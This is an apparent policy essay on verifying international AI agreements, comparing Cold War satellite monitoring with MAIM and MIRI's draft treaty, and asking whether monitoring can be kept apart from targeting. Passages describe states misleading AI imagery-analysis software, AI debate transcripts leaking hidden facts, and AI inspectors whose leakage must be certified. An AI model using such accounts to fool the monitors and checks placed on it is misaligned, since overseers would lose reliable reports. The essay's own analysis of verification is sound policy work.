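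Encrypted laboratory traffic can be treated more leniently than encrypted missile test data, because most of an AI developer's traffic would have nothing to do with any treaty limit. Missile test data helps to measure properties that the arms treaties limited, such as throw-weight. For that reason, after a long quarrel over encryption, Washington and Moscow eventually agreed to broadcast the data from most tests in readable form.

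Jamming a radar satellite is the clearest violation in the table, but it could still be disputed. Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and can see through cloud, so they are valuable where cameras often fail. The American interpretation that Krass recorded covers only "passive sensors" and would exclude them, although Gleason and Riesbeck count them among probable NTM. The jammer might also belong to an airbase ten kilometers from the data center. Krass notes that states have always reserved the right to block intelligence collection unrelated to a treaty, and China could say it was doing so. An agreed list of protected areas around large data centers would help, because jamming inside one would count as a breach whatever its purpose.

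Roofs are the most likely source of complaints, because they are common and each one hides something from view. Requiring advance notice of new covers, with a reason for each, would make most of these complaints routine administrative matters.

### Noticing and attributing

The operator of a jammed satellite usually knows within hours that something is wrong. But if an AI analyst is misled into reporting that a building is a warehouse, the report has the same format and apparent confidence as any other, so nobody has a reason to check it.

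A government would therefore usually discover the deception when other evidence contradicted the software's conclusion. An informant might describe chips in the warehouse, or a power line might carry far more electricity than a warehouse needs. Agencies can make such contradictions more likely by having people check a random sample of the pictures that the software dismissed, running a second system built by a different team, and keeping the original pictures so that later software can re-examine them. They can also test the software regularly on sites they already know.

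Once analysts find a mistake, they have to decide whether anyone caused it, because these systems also make plenty of ordinary errors. Repeated mistakes at the same site are only weak evidence of deception, since the software may misread an unusual building on every pass. If the software missed one large data center in ten by accident and its errors were independent, it would miss the same site on five separate passes about once in 100,000 cases. The actual chance is higher because the errors are not independent. A persistent mistake at one site is therefore a good reason to have a person look at the images, but it is not enough to justify accusing China.

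Krass ranked alleged treaty violations on a scale, from deliberate cheating for military gain down to suspicions where no violation exists and the monitoring side has misread its information. Soviet and American officials made many allegations near the lower end of that scale without AI, and automated analysis would probably lead to more.

How hard it is to attribute a deception depends on where it took place. If a scene in western China was arranged to fool American software, the Chinese government almost certainly did it or allowed it, and only the intent is in doubt. Tampering inside an American system is much harder to trace, because the hackers may have worked through computers in several countries, and a third state might want to set the United States and China against each other. EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cyber arms control*, a teaching text, says that attribution problems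 make breaches of a cyber agreement tricky or even impossible to identify.

In a dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt, computer scientist Thomas Reinhold developed a technical way for an accused state to give plausible assurance that it was not involved in a cyber incident, as a means of calming a crisis. This could help an innocent government, but it would help much less when the accused state's intelligence services consider any such disclosure worse than the accusation.

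Even a government with proof may keep quiet. To complain that China had misled its software, the United States would have to explain what the software looks for and how the deception worked, which would make the next deception easier. The complaint would also reveal which hidden site the United States had found. MIRI's draft gives the accused five days to answer a complaint. That suits a blinded satellite, where the harm is obvious and the question is simple, but an agency that discovers its analysts have been wrong about a building for months has little to gain from a quick answer. It will probably correct its estimate, retrain the software and keep watching the building without telling anyone.

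## Whether monitoring can be kept apart from targeting

Arms treaties never removed the suspicion that a rival was using its satellites to choose targets, but they gave satellite monitoring a separate purpose, verifying compliance. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a state watches a rival's projects partly to learn when and where to sabotage them.

### How watching leads to sabotage

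In MAIM, spying is the first step toward sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues link the two again when they urge states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects. Their first two suggestions are to gather intelligence on what developers are working on and on their scientists' professional activities. An agency would need the same information to find out whether the work was dangerous.

Agreed inspections would not separate monitoring from targeting. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections partly so that states need not rely on spies alone when deciding whether sabotage is justified. They add that the results could help confine a conflict to AI programs and so spare populations. This would be humane, but it would still be targeting, because governments would be using the findings to choose which sites to attack and which to spare.

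*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, requires inspectors to take "absolute care" with the inspected country's secrets and report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But they report to the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and the same article requires the treaty's technical body to give both countries everything it receives or produces, without filtering. That includes registers of the location, type and number of chips in every large cluster, which each government updates every 90 days. The data is intended for checking compliance, but nothing in the article stops either country from using it to plan the attacks that Article XII permits as a last resort. The draft's commentary presents it as an advantage that consolidated chips are easier both to monitor and to disable.

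### Missile fields in the same photographs

Cold War satellites also served both monitoring and targeting. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote the space historian T. A. Heppenheimer as saying that by June 1964 the CORONA satellites had photographed all 25 Soviet missile complexes then in existence, and that the CIA would have seen any new ones. Coverage like this later allowed the United States to verify a freeze on missile launchers. American war plans also targeted Soviet missile sites, and the planners had no better source for their positions than these photographs.

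The skills used for monitoring and targeting overlap as much as the images do. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank SCSP, lists highly consequential achievements of human imagery analysts: identifying Osama bin Laden's compound, monitoring arms transfers, warning of ballistic missiles and assessing battlefields. Of these, only the work on arms transfers resembles treaty monitoring, and the compound was a target.

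The non-interference clause nevertheless lasted, in one treaty or another, for more than fifty years. One reason is that knowing where a missile was did not make a first strike safe. Concrete protected the silos, submarines were hidden at sea, and neither side could count on destroying enough of the other's weapons to prevent retaliation. Under START I, the two sides even told each other where their missiles were. MIRI's drafters cite a classified agreement, part of that treaty, on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for all declared strategic arms.

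Blinding a satellite would also have achieved little, because silos do not move. Once the Americans had photographed one, a Soviet laser could not make its position secret again. Each side also depended on its own satellites.

Some writers see the military knowledge gained from monitoring as a benefit. Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control* proposes a noninterference treaty that would let each power track the growth and movement of the others' nuclear and conventional forces. According to the article, this would ease fears of an arms race and deter military adventures. On this view, the noninterference clause never depended on keeping treaty monitoring separate from other military intelligence.

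Part of this carries over to AI. Data centers are as immobile as silos, so a laser would again come too late to hide one that a rival had already found. But they are much easier to destroy, and a country that lost its main AI sites might have nothing like submarines to fall back on. In the Cold War, the United States also threatened to fire on Soviet missile fields only if the Soviet Union started a war, whereas under MAIM it would threaten to attack a Chinese data center in peacetime because of what monitoring showed about the work inside. So the Cold War record is good evidence that a clause can protect a satellite used for both monitoring and targeting, but weak evidence that it can protect one whose owner has announced that it may attack what the satellite finds.

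### Proving what an agency did not collect

A company that finds an intruder on its network cannot tell whether the intruder means to spy or to sabotage. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas extends this point to espionage in general and compares the problem to the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes its rivals feel less safe.

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, examines how four new technologies affect arms control: small satellites, drones, AI and digital additive manufacturing (including 3D printing). Vaynman argues that better monitoring does not always make agreements easier, because of the transparency-security trade-off. A technology's effect depends on how much it improves a state's ability to monitor on its own, whether it allows "demonstrable control over information", and whether it makes concealment easier or harder.

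AI analysis of satellite pictures meets some of these tests better than others. It improves a state's own monitoring, which reduces the need for inspectors. It may help analysts notice a covered building, but it may equally help a cheating state design the cover. It does worst on control over information, because American software that counts cooling units at a Chinese site can also map the site and compare it with last month's pictures, and Beijing cannot tell whether it did.

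Even if the American agency deletes everything except the count, Beijing will plan for the worst unless the agency can prove it. Proof would require letting Chinese officials examine American intelligence computers, which no American government would allow. Proving control over the data is therefore close to impossible for satellites. It is more realistic for data that the watched state hands over itself, because that state knows what its rival received.

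### A one-gigawatt site

The overlap between monitoring and targeting is larger for some kinds of information than for others. Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, the looser of the limits in some proposals, and American analysts are watching a hypothetical Chinese site that draws one gigawatt. The site could hold about a million H100-equivalents. A single job using all of them at a third of full speed would pass the limit in about five weeks, while one using a tenth of them would take almost a year. To tell whether a run breaks the ban, the analysts therefore need to know how many chips are working together and for how long, as well as the size of the site.

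| Information | To judge whether a prohibited run is under way | To plan an attack | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the site is | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| How many chips it has | Needed, because it sets the fastest possible run | Wanted, because it shows how much the site matters | Yes |
| How the chips are connected | Needed, because it shows whether they can share one job | Of some use | Partly |
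| How busy they are, and since when | Needed | Wanted, because it shows how far the project has gone | Yes |
| Whether they are training a model or serving customers | Needed | Wanted, because it decides whether to attack at all | Yes |
| Layout of power and cooling | Only the total capacity matters | Wanted | No |
| Guards and staff | Not needed | Wanted | No |
| Spare capacity and backups elsewhere | Not needed | Wanted, because it shows whether an attack would achieve much | No |
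| The model itself | Not needed for a limit on computation | Wanted, by a thief | No |

Everything the analysts need is of some use to an attacker. An attacker also wants four things the analysts don't need, mostly about how to attack and whether an attack would work. A perfect filter could withhold those four things without weakening the monitoring.

However, a single satellite picture can contain information from more than one of these rows. A picture sharp enough to count the fans on the cooling units also shows where the units are, so for satellites the layout belongs in the overlap too.

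Filtering cannot remove information about what the chips are doing, because monitoring exists to provide it. Under MAIM, that information is also the justification for sabotage. Even a one-word weekly report, with no map or numbers, would give a potential saboteur the most important thing they need to know.

### Promises about use, and separate offices

The simplest way to separate monitoring from targeting is for the parties to promise it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines a leak as any unauthorized access, and assumes that the parties authorize only narrow access for checking compliance. The distinction then depends on purpose, so an officer checking compliance may use a register of chips that would count as leaked if it reached an officer choosing targets. Only the government that employs them both can tell whether that has happened.

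Lubin offers a legal version of the idea, treating peacetime spying as a privilege that other states need not tolerate. Lubin recognizes two legitimate justifications for it, advancing a state's national security and promoting international stability and cooperation, and would treat some other uses as an abuse of the right. This could rule out copying a Chinese developer's training code to benefit an American company, but it would hardly rule out targeting, since any government would describe preparations to stop a dangerous AI project as a matter of national security.

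A purpose limit can at least apply to satellites, as it did in the 1972 clause. Both sides knew that the pictures were also used for other purposes, but nobody could verify what those were.

A promise to keep monitoring apart from targeting would be a little firmer if treaty analysts worked in a separate agency from military planners and kept their own files. The United States is moving the other way, giving imagery analysts wider access to Maven, the planners' system. An article from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes the risk of relying on outdated files, citing a Military Times investigation into a targeting failure at a school. The investigation found that Maven had probably processed old data that still classified the site as a military compound, although the school had been civilian for more than a decade.

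Monitoring files could cause similar mistakes. If analysts listed a building as a suspected training site in 2027 and its owner later used it for ordinary cloud services, the old entry might still be in the planners' system during a crisis. The watching state therefore has its own reason to keep monitoring files separate from targeting files. But the case can also support the opposite conclusion, because planners who never talk to the people watching a site are more likely to rely on an old file.

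### Coarser and slower reports

Another approach is to collect or share data too coarse for an attacker to use, which works well when monitoring needs only a rough answer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI chips could work out their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach them from several known points. The result would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to show that a chip is still in the right country but not to find the building it is in.

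Satellites can sometimes be used for simple checks as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes "cooperative technical means", a middle path between a state's own satellites and inspections on the ground. The INF Treaty included an early example, requiring Soviet crews to open their shelter roofs on request. An AI version might cover sites that the parties had agreed to switch off. MIRI's draft requires owners to power down chips whose use nobody can verify. A site that is off should look cold to a thermal satellite, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from that.

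Determining whether a running site is breaking a limit requires much more detailed information. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) considers a verifier who only reads a site's power consumption and checks the number format the operator has declared for its calculations. This gives a loose worst-case bound on the computing that the operator could be hiding. To tighten the bound, the verifier can rerun the declared work on its own hardware and measure the energy it takes. The verifier's chips may behave differently from the operator's, and the study measured this difference in the easiest case, using three more chips of the same model. Rerunning the work also requires the operator to share its code, which it would be much less willing to do than share power readings. The tighter bound therefore sacrifices most of the privacy that made the coarse data attractive.

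Delaying reports protects only facts that go out of date. A six-month-old report on how busy the chips were would be of little use to an attacker, but the site's location would still be correct. Delay also makes warnings come too late. Suppose the operator of the gigawatt site reports monthly and the reports go out a month late. A run that used the whole site and began on the first day of a month would be over before any foreign official read about it. Daley writes that a system which detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

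### Who sees the evidence

A joint body such as the one Daley imagines could hold the evidence and give the two governments only its conclusions. MIRI's drafters chose to share all the evidence because they expect each government to insist on its own analysis. They are probably right, since a president deciding whether China was secretly building superintelligence would not accept a committee's word. If so, a joint body would mainly collect information for two intelligence services.

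The INF Treaty limited what inspectors could see without using a neutral body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that for thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate for banned SS-20s. The treaty's inspection rules let them weigh vehicles big enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, x-ray them. Because any missile had to leave by the gate, the Americans could check for banned ones without seeing the assembly line.

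A trained model can leave a building as data, so a guard at the gate would not notice it. MIRI's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the computers inside. Taps on the data center's network would collect evidence of the servers' work and send it to an auditing environment, which would analyze it and release only a controlled disclosure. Technicians could fit the system to existing data centers quickly, and because it controls how information moves, the two governments would not first have to agree on a chip they both trust.

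### Filterability and the tests so far

Daley turns Vaynman's idea of control into a requirement called filterability. The answer about compliance must be separable from everything else, both technically and in how institutions handle it, and the inspected country must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore what they were not meant to see is not enough. Before anyone installs such a system, a technical body would state which attackers the system must withstand, then test how much it reveals when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data.

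Nobody has yet tested, at the scale of a treaty, whether monitoring can be kept apart from targeting. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but cautions that it does not establish filterability for a whole system facing a hostile state. Whether monitoring of the largest AI sites can achieve filterability against such a state "remains conjecture".

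Repeated questions are a particular difficulty. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) is a mathematical study of AI systems that examine each other's arguments to help an overseer reach a decision. Under its assumptions, small deviations from honest behavior barely affect the accuracy of the decision, but the transcript reveals more of a hidden fact with every step. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to the transcript's length until it levels off. An overseer who checked only whether the decisions were right would miss this. Ending an exchange early can also reveal information.

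Tight limits on a report protect a model from theft much better than they hide a project's schedule. A weekly yes-or-no report from the gigawatt site would be far more restricted than a debate. In a year it would contain 52 answers, and so at most 52 bits of information, which is too little to reconstruct a model. But the answers could still show when a project started, paused and resumed, and an operator's refusal to answer one week would also be informative.

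Commercial AI has a related problem, because providers of "confidential" services promise not to read customers' data but still need to catch abuse. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that reviews the data automatically and releases only predefined kinds of safety signals. The paper argues that this limit is not enough, and that users should be able to inspect each disclosure to check that it fits its stated purpose. Daley wants something similar for governments. Between governments, though, an operator who could read every report would also learn what the inspectors considered suspicious, and could adjust its next run accordingly.

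### Software inspectors and reporting chips

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that would report little more than a verdict. The host could erase such an inspector once it had reported, whereas a human inspector would remember the building's layout. According to Sify, a Chinese system of this general kind for nuclear inspections distinguished real warheads from decoys 99 percent of the time in trials. If that is accurate, it is encouraging, but warheads have a physical signature, and there is no agreed signature for a dangerous training run.

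Scher and Thiergart think that an AI system both sides trusted could check complex properties of a model while revealing nothing else, though this would require favorable developments in AI. Both sides would have to trust the system not to leak secrets as well as not to make mistakes. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding a leak from certifying that leaks are sufficiently unlikely. A single prompt that makes a model reveal a secret proves that it leaks. To certify the model, a tester must show that the chance of a leak stays below a set limit for every prompt in an agreed range. A search with a limited budget can find one leak and still miss others. China would want the certification before letting an American-approved AI inspector into its best laboratory.

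*Security without Dystopia* suggests a safeguard for cases where a verdict alone is not enough. AI systems would search the raw data and report only relevant evidence, and any closer examination would require cryptographic keys from several parties. At the gigawatt site, American analysts could not open the underlying records unless China also used its key. China could refuse, but its refusal would count against it.

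Chips could also report on themselves. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new verification tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. This claim can be made precise for cryptographic reports. Daley notes that, under stated assumptions, a well-specified zero-knowledge protocol, which proves a statement without revealing why it is true, can limit what its transcript reveals. MIRI's drafters estimate that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand a state trying to cheat in secret are two to five years away, and that less secure versions are possible in months.

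However, hardware that reports on chip use can also enable sabotage. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes hardware-enabled mechanisms as a way to monitor, regulate and control AI development. In MIRI's draft, the permitted mechanisms include remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify their use. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly list joint off-switches among the measures that would make MAIM more stable. A chip that reports on its use and can also be switched off by a foreign party is both a sensor and a weapon. Governments that want chips to serve only verification would have to specify a design that reports without allowing remote shutdown.

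Most of these separations apply only to channels that the watched state helps to run.

| Separation | What it limits | Does it bind a state's own satellites? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | How a government uses the data | On paper, but a rival cannot check |
| Separate agencies | Which officials see the data | If the watching state chooses, but a rival cannot check |
| Coarse or delayed data | How detailed and recent the data is | No |
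| Joint bodies | What each government receives | No |
| Filterability | What a channel collects, keeps and discloses | No |
| AI inspectors | What leaves the site | No |
| Cryptographic or on-chip reports | What the hardware reveals | No |

Daley concedes that cooperative safeguards cannot restrict what national intelligence systems infer from other sources. An American planner could also combine sources, getting the location and layout of the gigawatt site from a satellite and the verdict from a carefully filtered report.

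Filtering is still useful because the verdict can also protect the site. If American officials suspected a building on satellite evidence alone, a credible report that it was serving customers would take it off their list. A government that gets a reliable answer through a filtered channel also has less reason to hack the developer for it, which would give the government much more information useful to an attacker.

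### Whether deterrence needs the overlap

Completely separating monitoring from targeting might defeat the purpose of MAIM. If the officials who discover a dangerous project can never tell anyone who could act, the government behind the project has nothing to fear. MIRI makes a version of this argument in its commentary, writing that the expectation of a credible disabling action strengthens deterrence and that the deterrence arrangement is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

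The argument is right that monitoring and targeting need some of the same information. To threaten the gigawatt site, the United States has to know where it is and roughly what it is doing, which its analysts need to know anyway. It does not need the operator's floor plans or staff lists to make the threat believable because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, no above-ground data center can withstand modern missiles. Inspectors who brought such details home would add little to the threat and give China a strong reason to keep them out.

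A deterrent need not threaten the AI site itself. Hendrycks and colleagues mention threats against assets unrelated to AI, and MIRI's draft lists sanctions and visa bans among the steps that normally come before force. A government can impose sanctions without knowing where a site's cooling units are, so the more a deterrent relies on sanctions, the less it needs the overlap between monitoring and targeting.

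Deterrence also depends on sparing a government that behaves well. If Beijing expects an attack on its data centers whatever they are used for, it gains nothing by keeping them harmless. Washington would have to convince Beijing both that it could strike a data center and that it would not do so if the inspectors cleared the site. A filtered verdict would help make that assurance credible only if it affected the decision to attack.

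That suggests putting the barrier later, between knowing about a site and attacking it, where a rival can see more of what happens. MIRI's draft partly does this. A government that uses force must publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting and the conditions under which it will stop. The Executive Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the Council decides by consensus, so it apparently could not find an American attack unjustified without the American vote.
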